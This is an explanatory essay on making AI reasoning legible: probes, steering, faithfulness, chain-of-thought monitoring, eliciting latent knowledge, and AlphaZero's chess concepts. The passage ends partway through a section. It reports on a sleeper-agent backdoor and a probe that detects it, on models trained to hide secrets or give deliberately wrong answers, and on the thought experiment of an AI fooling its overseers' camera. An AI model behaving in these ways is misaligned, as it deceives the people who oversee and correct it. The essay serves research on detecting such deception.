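# Whether an AI's thinking can be made legible to humans

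## What it would mean to read an AI's mind

Large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text, but in between they work only with numbers. Nobody writes the rules that turn the input into the output. In their research survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a model has learned, and mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that studies the numbers inside the network.

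Reading an AI's mind here means turning those numbers into an account that a person can follow and has some reason to believe. Finding a reason to believe an account is much harder than getting a fluent one, which a language model will produce on request.

### From a prompt to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "The bat slept in the" probably becomes five tokens. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token, several thousand numbers long in a large model. An activation is the list the network holds at one position in the text at one stage of the processing. At the start, the activation for "bat" is the same whether the word means the animal or a cricket bat.

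The activations then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer contains an attention module, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. The attention module has many "heads" that work in parallel. At each position, each head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and brings in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. At the final "the", one head might put most of its weight on "bat" and another on "slept".

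Neither module overwrites what was there before. Each adds its result to it:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention's update + MLP's update

The activation after the last layer therefore equals the numbers from the initial lookup plus everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The sum leaves out a rescaling step that real models also perform, but Barez and colleagues explain that it is close enough for researchers to split a computation into contributions from individual components.

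At the end, the model converts the activation at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Cave" might get 30 per cent and "attic" 12, with tokens that make no sense at the bottom. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce a whole essay.

Someone who wants to know what the system is doing can look in three places:

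- the outputs, meaning its answers and, if it can use tools, its actions;
- the chain of thought, a text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers;
- the activations.

The chain of thought is text that a model generates token by token, as it does its answer, rather than a record of its activations. The activations behind each word are as unreadable as any others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which people can tell, from actions, outputs and other available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. If that is right, monitoring will depend more on the activations.

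### Legible, faithful, complete, checkable

An account of a system's workings is legible if a person can follow it. It is faithful if it correctly states what caused the output, and complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the output. An account can have some of these properties and lack others, as three accounts of an invented case show. In this case, a bank's model refuses a loan, and we know for certain, as we never would in practice, that the only causes were the applicant's low income and her postcode.

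- "The applicant has changed jobs too often." Anyone can follow this, but it is false and it misses both causes. It is legible and nothing else.
- "Component 4,117 in layer 20 exceeded its threshold." Suppose that this component does track the postcode and did contribute to the refusal. The statement is then faithful, but it means nothing to the reader, and the income is missing.
- A printout of 50,000 quantities, each marked as a cause of the refusal. Income and postcode are both in there somewhere, so the list is complete. Nearly all the other entries had no effect, which makes it unfaithful, and no one could get through it.

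Having two of the properties may not be enough either. The explanation "Her income was too low" is legible and faithful, but it omits the fact a regulator would most want to know.

People usually judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this property plausibility and argue that human judgement can measure nothing else, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. They also warn against assuming that a useful explanation is faithful to how the model decided. They imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on, but in fact highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The tool would help users, because silly-looking highlights would warn them off the wrong answers,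 yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify and so will depart from what the model does on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

Legibility is easier to measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for "coverage", meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They then deliberately damaged good chains. Putting the text into a code such as Base64, or into an invented language, sharply lowered the legibility score. Deleting paragraphs lowered coverage, though the remaining text often stayed perfectly readable. Coverage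 is close to completeness but not identical to it, since a chain might contain a flawless derivation even though the model had the answer from memory. Emmons and colleagues did not try to score faithfulness, because nobody can yet interpret the internal computation well enough to compare the text with it. A thesis from November, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes much the same position a year later, with researchers assessing faithfulness through indirect tests whose results can change with the task and the model.

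An account should also be checkable, meaning that its reader can find out if it is wrong. Anyone with access to the bank's model can check the story about changing jobs by submitting the same application with a steady work history. If the model refuses again, that is evidence against the story. Other claims are harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a method for turning activations into English, reports that the resulting text is sometimes false. A reader can check what the text says about the conversation against the transcript, but there is no transcript of the model's internal reasoning.

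### Probes and steering

Researchers do have tools for testing small claims about activations. The most common is the probe, a small classifier that they train to read one property from the numbers. To find out whether a model distinguishes the two kinds of bat, they would collect its activations on many sentences about animals and many about sports equipment, then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for animals and low for equipment. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information. There are many such results. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered the grammatical structure of sentences, the truth of statements and even the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. The residual stream therefore holds a lot of information that never appears in the next token.

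A probe can find information that the model does not use, such as information left over from an early layer that no later layer draws on. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies the property it was trained to detect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses one such case, in which Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true. The probes did badly on negated statements, even after training on the same statements without the negation and on other negated statements, so they had probably learned some feature that accompanied truth in the training examples but not much beyond them. A sufficiently elaborate probe can also compute the property on its own, or fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

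For some purposes, a method of detecting dangerous behaviour can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. The experimenters took the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and built a probe from the difference. The probe separated the harmful cases from the normal ones with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing would get 50.

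Steering changes the activations while the model runs. In a simple version, researchers take two sets of prompts, such as requests that the model refuses and similar ones that it answers. They average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, *v*. They then replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the change. In published experiments, adding or subtracting the refusal direction strongly changed how often models refused. This is evidence of cause and effect, which a probe alone cannot provide. Researchers can also delete a probe's direction from the activation. If the model then gets worse at a task, the information probably mattered for that task, but if nothing changes they have learned little, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Even when steering produces the expected behaviour, it may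 have shifted several features at once or worked by a route that the model does not normally take, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

### Computation and experience

Everything so far concerns what a system computes, but the word "mind" also suggests a question about experience, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974 with *What is it like to be a bat?* For Nagel, an organism is conscious if there is "something it is like to be that organism". Many bats find their way by sending out cries and listening for the echoes. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down all day, but Nagel thought this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He argued that no description of an organism's functional states captures its conscious experience, since a robot could have the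 same states and experience nothing.

If Nagel is right, even a faithful and complete account of a language model's computation would leave open whether there is anything it is like to be that model. But interpretability researchers can study the computation without settling that question. For example, an investigator can find out that a system refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode without knowing whether the system feels anything. When researchers write that a model "thinks" or "knows" something, they need not be claiming that it has experiences.

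### Reasons to expect a foreign way of thinking

The bat is still a useful warning, because its senses and way of life differ from ours, and a language model's differ more. A model that learns only from text has never seen or heard anything, but has predicted tokens over far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The difference shows in how models learn words. Barez and colleagues report that the order depends mainly on how frequent the words are, whereas for children it also depends on how concrete and how long they are. Trained models also have sensitivities with no obvious human counterpart. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change the response, and that nobody knows how to reason about why.

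Their main argument is that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and that even the concepts that seem to match probably differ in some ways. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win. Some general pattern on the board presumably led to the move, but people have yet to work out what it was. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, has supplied chess concepts that grandmasters lacked. Familiar labels can also mislead. In 2017 researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, so that readers do not assume it matches what people mean by sentiment. Most interpretability research looks for concepts that people already have, so nobody has a good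 estimate of how many others machines have.

Language is also sequential, while a transformer's attention heads work in parallel within every layer and at every position in the prompt. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that space is surely redundant or noise, so the true gap must be smaller. Words can describe things that happen at the same time, but a description of a single activation will either leave a lot out or be very long.

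However, language models learn from human writing, and to predict what people will write next, it helps to keep track of what people keep track of, such as who did what to whom, and in what tone. The success of probes for grammar is consistent with this. The strongest version of the argument is that the remaining gap between models' concepts and people's will close by itself as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap narrowed while machines were approaching human ability and should widen again once they pass it. Studies of whether separately trained networks come to resemble each other do not settle the matter. Barez and colleagues report decent evidence that networks arrive at similar algorithms, but say the evidence that they represent things in the same way rests on fragile measures. Even if networks do resemble each other, they might not resemble people. The human-like way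 an assistant talks doesn't settle the matter either, because its developers train it to play a human-like character.

Human concepts and a language model's concepts probably overlap a lot for everyday subjects, but it would be rash to count on that elsewhere. AlphaGo began with records of human games, then improved by playing against itself. Language models that learn by trial and error after training on human text may drift from human concepts in a similar way.

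Even if every concept in a model had a plain English name, one obstacle would remain, because the model might contain information that its reader lacks. A chemist can understand the statement that a batch contains a certain impurity but, without a way to test for it, have no idea whether it is true. Testing the translation on easier questions is of limited help, because two ways of translating the same activations into English can agree on everything the chemist can check and still give different answers about the batch.

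## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known version of this problem is a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI protects a diamond from thieves by operating a vault full of sensors, locks and other devices. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the devices. The AI is built around a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would score well.

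Many of these sequences will be too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera, and its predicted video would look perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to rely on adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

The predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly, though, unless something in its computation reflected the swap. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. This knowledge is latent, meaning it is inside the system but does not show in the output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the system to report it. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and stick to clear cases, where the question is about something concrete, the system's answer is plainly wrong, and its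 good predictions depend on a part of the computation that tracks the right answer.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in English. The developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that its answers stay honest in situations where people can't be sure.

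To see what such training might produce, Christiano and colleagues picture both the predictor and a human observer as Bayes nets, diagrams of variables with arrows showing what depends on what. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has one for where the diamond is. Training could then lead to either of two reporters:

- The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It checks the points inside the vault, finds no diamond at any of them, and answers that the diamond is gone.
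- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | No | No | No |
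| The system swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, by steps nobody can follow | No reliable label | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can go into the training data. Suppose that people label only what they are sure of and never make a mistake. Then for every training example:

direct translator's answer = truth = human label = human simulator's answer

Both reporters have the same training loss, which is the error that training is meant to reduce, and more examples of the same kind will never distinguish them. Their answers differ only on questions that people would get wrong, so people cannot supply the correct labels for those questions. If some of the training labels are wrong, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes.

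The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the thought experiment, later ran a contest for solutions. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both because its input is the same.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since turned the argument into a theorem. It defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. The paper proves that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour any of several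 equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem gives no probability for this, and real training reaches some networks more easily than others with the same score. Perhaps it favours honest ones, but developers would need a reason to think so.

### Three fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for a possible case in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The case need not be likely, because the researchers want a method that works however the network thinks.

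One proposal is to get better labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits one that the watchers overlook. A reporter that imitates the watchers now gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it. But a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough person who checks for all hundred flaws would match every label, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

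AI assistants might teach people the physics, but the breaker answers that training a network may take far fewer resources than acquiring knowledge through any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. People might try to replace their own picture of the world with the network's, but that picture might not include the concept of a diamond.

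Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts with which a mind or model represents the world. A person thinks about solid objects, but a predictor might represent only atoms, or might use large-scale patterns that people have no words for. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the network's internal quantities do not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. Finding the diamond would then take a long calculation over many of these quantities, and it is unclear how people would tell the right calculation from a wrong one. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues leave this difficulty out by assuming that people and the system share the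 same variables, so their theorem holds even without a mismatch. They point out that when there is a mismatch, it is not even clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the system's model.

Another proposal is to penalise complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the AI's ontology and the human one, so the penalty should favour the translator. But the dictionary grows as the two ontologies diverge, while the size of the simulator depends only on how people think. If the ontologies differ enough, the dictionary becomes larger than the simulator, and the penalty favours the simulator.

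The cleverest proposal uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor presumably computes the theft before it computes the video of the pedestal. The direct translator can answer as soon as the theft is computed, but the human simulator has to wait for the video. The developers could therefore penalise a reporter for using the later stages of the computation. To defeat this, the breaker imagines a very competent robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it is not yet settled whether it will be stolen. A bad reporter could answer "yes" at that point, before the direct translator could answer.

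The counterexamples don't show that the fixes would fail on a real network. Christiano and colleagues thought several of the fixes made training less likely to produce a human simulator, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent. Five years later, the counterexamples are still a useful list of things to check before trusting a reporter.

### Quine, Davidson and the field linguist

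Philosophers had met a similar problem in human language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any known one. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", points at more rabbits, asks "Gavagai?" and gets agreement. But the word could also mean "attached rabbit parts", since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the *same* gavagai as before, but only after translating the word for "same", and that word can be translated so that "rabbit parts" still fits the answers. Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, with no further fact to make one of them right.

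The vault problem is less deep than Quine's in one respect, because there is a fact about which reporter is right, even if it is hard to discover. The direct translator and the human simulator agree only on the cases that people have checked, and someone who could enter the vault and test the stone would learn which was right about the fake. Something closer to Quine's problem would return under a severe ontology mismatch, where several ways of matching "diamond" to the predictor's quantities might work equally well.

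Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, began from Quine's linguist and reached a more comforting conclusion. An interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe together, and can begin only by assuming that they are right about most things. In Davidson's example, a friend sees a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and admires the handsome "yawl", another type of boat. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently rather than mistaking what he sees. Disagreements make sense only against a background of agreement, and Davidson argued that we could never judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. If we could translate nothing in some alien activity, we would have no grounds for calling it a language.

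Davidson's argument offers some reassurance about a model's speech, since a system that talks fluently about diamonds and thieves must share a good deal with us, or we could not follow it. But the argument doesn't limit how strange the model's activations could be, because the predictor can run the vault perfectly well whether or not its internal quantities count as a language.

Davidson's principle of charity could also mislead us here. An interpreter following it prefers readings on which the speaker agrees with the interpreter, and the reporter that agrees with people most is the human simulator. Davidson did leave room for errors that we can explain. In his example, the friend's good eyesight helps us judge whether the friend is mistaken about the boat or is using the word unusually. Similarly, if we had separate evidence that the predictor had worked out the swap, we might conclude that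 when the reporter calls the diamond "safe", it means that the diamond will look safe.

Activations can provide some of that evidence. A field linguist has only what people say and what is going on around them, but a researcher with access to a network can run it on the same input a thousand times and change one word. The researcher can also record the activations while the model gives a false answer, then alter those activations to see whether the answer changes. If the model's predictions never depend on the quantity someone has labelled "diamond", the label is probably wrong.

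But activations do not come with English labels. Researchers can call a direction in them "truth" only by matching it to something they already understand, usually statements people can check. For those statements, what is true and what people believe are nearly always the same. Representing both would help a network predict human text, so the match rarely shows which one the direction represents. Methods that produce whole sentences from activations have the same problem, because a high score for reconstructing the activations from the sentences doesn't establish what the words mean.

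### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are the trouble, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They took yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". After subtracting the average activation for each answer, to remove traces of the words themselves, they trained a probe to turn each activation into a probability of being true. The probe never saw the right answers. Its only aim was to make this quantity small:

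[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence. Burns and colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search. Across ten datasets it averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and correcting their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with the right labels reached 83.7 per cent. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make the models give more wrong answers. This didn't work on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 per cent to 70.9, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1 per cent to 83.8.

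A year after this result, which had looked like a start on ELK, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula isn't specific to truth. A probe can score just as well by tracking any other property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If it does, the probe assigns 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and if it doesn't, the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the formula's total is zero, the best possible score.

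A real probe may be unable to compute such a property, so the proof doesn't establish what training will find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to chance, and many perfectly distinguished the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and then gave her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative at random. The probes learned to report Alice's opinion from the model's activations, which is a simple form of human simulator. A model trained to follow instructions showed the effect as clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

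Newer methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. This search finds whatever concept stands out most to the model, which may not be the one we want. When the experimenters secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, as they had expected, because the model had no information about this preference. Using human labels instead can limit a model to human-level performance. In a second test, guessing a blogger's gender from the text, language models are far better than people, and prompts with labels from weaker human judges failed to bring out the models' full ability.

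Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compared a range of these methods on harder data. On a set of political claims, most methods detected a claim's political leaning even when the prompt was about whether the claim was correct. They also tested the approach from the vault, training a probe on easy labelled statements about which number is larger and applying it to harder questions. No method did reliably well when the data contained a distracting feature, had far more examples of one kind than the other, or included questions with no definite answer, and combining methods only partly helped.

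### Models with a known secret

Other researchers build a small version of the problem whose answer they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One model hinted at a secret word (such as "gold") without saying it. Another followed instructions hidden in a code, and a third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret.

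In the most effective technique, which needed no access to activations, the auditor began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model continue. This and a related technique, in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender, but did much worse on the secret word. Reading the activations also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, in which case its activations at that moment would not contain it.

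They also report that, for an earlier draft, they trained two of the models without mixing in ordinary conversations. This left traces of the secret throughout the activations, which made methods that read activations look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, confirms that how a model learns a secret affects how easily it can be found. Models that learned a behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. In *AuditBench*, too, an AI investigator did best with tools that use only inputs and outputs.

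In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided planting secrets by studying Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they evidently had the information. The test used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which other models had supplied and checked. One of the best techniques dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which a censored assistant avoids the question and then a speaker called "Unbiased AI" begins to answer. A censored model asked to judge its own answers spotted the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. No technique eliminated all the falsehoods.

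Activations are more useful for distinguishing a model that hides an answer from one that never had it, since both may give the same wrong output. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) borrowed a police technique that looks for a stronger reaction when a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among false ones. For each of a set of multiple-choice questions that the model gets right when it has no reason to hide anything, the method subtracts the average activation at the wrong options from the activation at the correct one. It then averages these differences into a single direction. On a new question, the method picks the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction as the one the model "recognises".

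Dingeto instructed eight models to give wrong answers. The method identified the answer they were hiding 70 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 per cent on questions whose answers they did not know and 25 per cent for guessing. After "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, accuracy fell to about the level for unknown questions. The direction the method uses also affects behaviour. Adding it at a wrong option made one model choose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions of the same size. This is good evidence that a model can hold an answer its output conceals. Dingeto accepts that a model trained to evade the method could defeat it.

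Failures in these tests are better evidence than successes of how a method would work on a system that knows more than we do. A method that can't find the word "gold" in a small model is unlikely to find something subtler in a large one. Successes are weaker evidence partly because the secrets are short and easy to put into English, so no ontology mismatch can arise. Dingeto's direction also comes from questions whose answers people already know. It separates what a model recognises from what it says, but it might be tracking either the truth or the answer an examiner would accept, and we would need to tell those apart to protect the diamond. Similarly, the "Unbiased AI" prompt can get a model to talk about Tiananmen because the training text contains accurate accounts of it. No such text exists for something that only the AI has worked out, so the prompt might then produce what a well-informed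 person would say, as the human simulator does.

A better test would use questions that people get wrong but the experimenter can answer correctly. For example, researchers could train a reporter on labels from novices and score it against labels from experts. This would expose a reporter that had learned to imitate novices, but not one that had learned to imitate experts.

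## AlphaZero's chess concepts and whether people can learn them

The best chess programs find moves that the strongest human players miss, and researchers can check a move by having programs play on from it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is especially useful to study because it learned chess without seeing a human game.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaZero's two parts. Given a position, a neural network produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to explore many continuations and produces better move probabilities than the network's own. The network starts with random settings, so its early play is close to random. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities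 and the result of each game. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. McGrath and colleagues ran this loop for a million training steps.

### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether AlphaZero had learned anything like human chess concepts. They collected formulas that calculate such concepts from a position. Some, such as those for king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. They wrote another 116 themselves, including one for whether a player still has both bishops. They then trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games to predict each concept from the network's activations at each layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

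The probes predicted many of the concepts well, though rarely perfectly. They usually did much worse on the raw board or on the untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read. For many concepts the improvement came quickly, after about 32,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece. After AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps on games against itself, the weights in their formula were close to the values in beginners' chess books, where a queen is worth nine pawns.

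The resemblance was weaker deeper in the network. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers. In a few cases, including Stockfish's measure of threats, the probes became less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. When the researchers broke the later activations down into recurring patterns without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns.

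One probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position well, but the quantity it found may not have been exactly that score. The researchers looked at the probe's most extreme errors. In all 12 of these errors where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. They attribute the errors to AlphaZero's network having to look ahead slightly, whereas Stockfish's formula leaves that to the engine's search.

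In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes recognised concepts such as control of the centre with 70 to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations". This may be too strong, because the late layers might hold the same concepts in a form that simple probes cannot detect, or they might keep only what the network needs to choose a move.

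### Searching for a concept without a name

Training a probe requires labelled examples, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using AlphaZero's own choices as the labels.

Schut and colleagues first looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contained ideas missing from human ones. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered in each case. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw boards showed no such gap (728 against 730), so the difference did not come simply from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions. They took this as a hint that AlphaZero's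 games did contain such ideas, and concentrated on layer 19 and a later layer involved in choosing moves.

They then picked positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker on average. The difference between them was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

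In each position, the search yields a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, and assume that the preferred line contains more of the concept than a rejected line at every step. They look for the *v* that makes this sum as small as possible:

|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

while meeting this condition at every step *t*:

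*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the activation at step *t* of the preferred line and *z*⁻(*t*) is the activation at the same step of the rejected one. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Keeping the sum small sets most of the numbers in *v* to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. (A list made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the two sides need to differ by some minimum amount.)

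Many solutions would fit a single pair of lines by accident, so the researchers add conditions from other rejected lines, including some that branch off a move or two later. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. The task is a convex optimisation problem, so a standard solver can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than its neighbours.

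### The teachability and novelty filters

This procedure produces many candidates. Some are familiar concepts and others fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues filter them in two stages.

The teachability filter keeps a concept only if another network can learn it from examples. For each candidate, the researchers look for prototypes, which are other positions where the same *v* scores AlphaZero's preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every step. They randomly split these into a training set and a test set. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The researchers train it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on the training set, then measure how often the two agree on the test set. For comparison, they train other copies of the student on random positions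 from AlphaZero's games.

In the plotted examples, students that studied prototypes improved far more than those that studied random positions. Brief training on a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that self-play would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

The novelty filter compares each remaining *v* with the two collections of games. From the activations on each collection, the researchers calculate a set of basic directions, then see how closely they can rebuild *v* by combining the first *k* of them:

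novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

A concept passes only if this number is positive for every *k* tested. The filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both stages.

"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter compares only what happens in two collections of games. A grandmaster might understand a "novel" idea well but seldom get the chance to play it. Schut and colleagues had to ask people to find out whether the concepts were new to them.

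### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part in the study, all of them current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, in three phases. The players first tried to find the best move in four prototype puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

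| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

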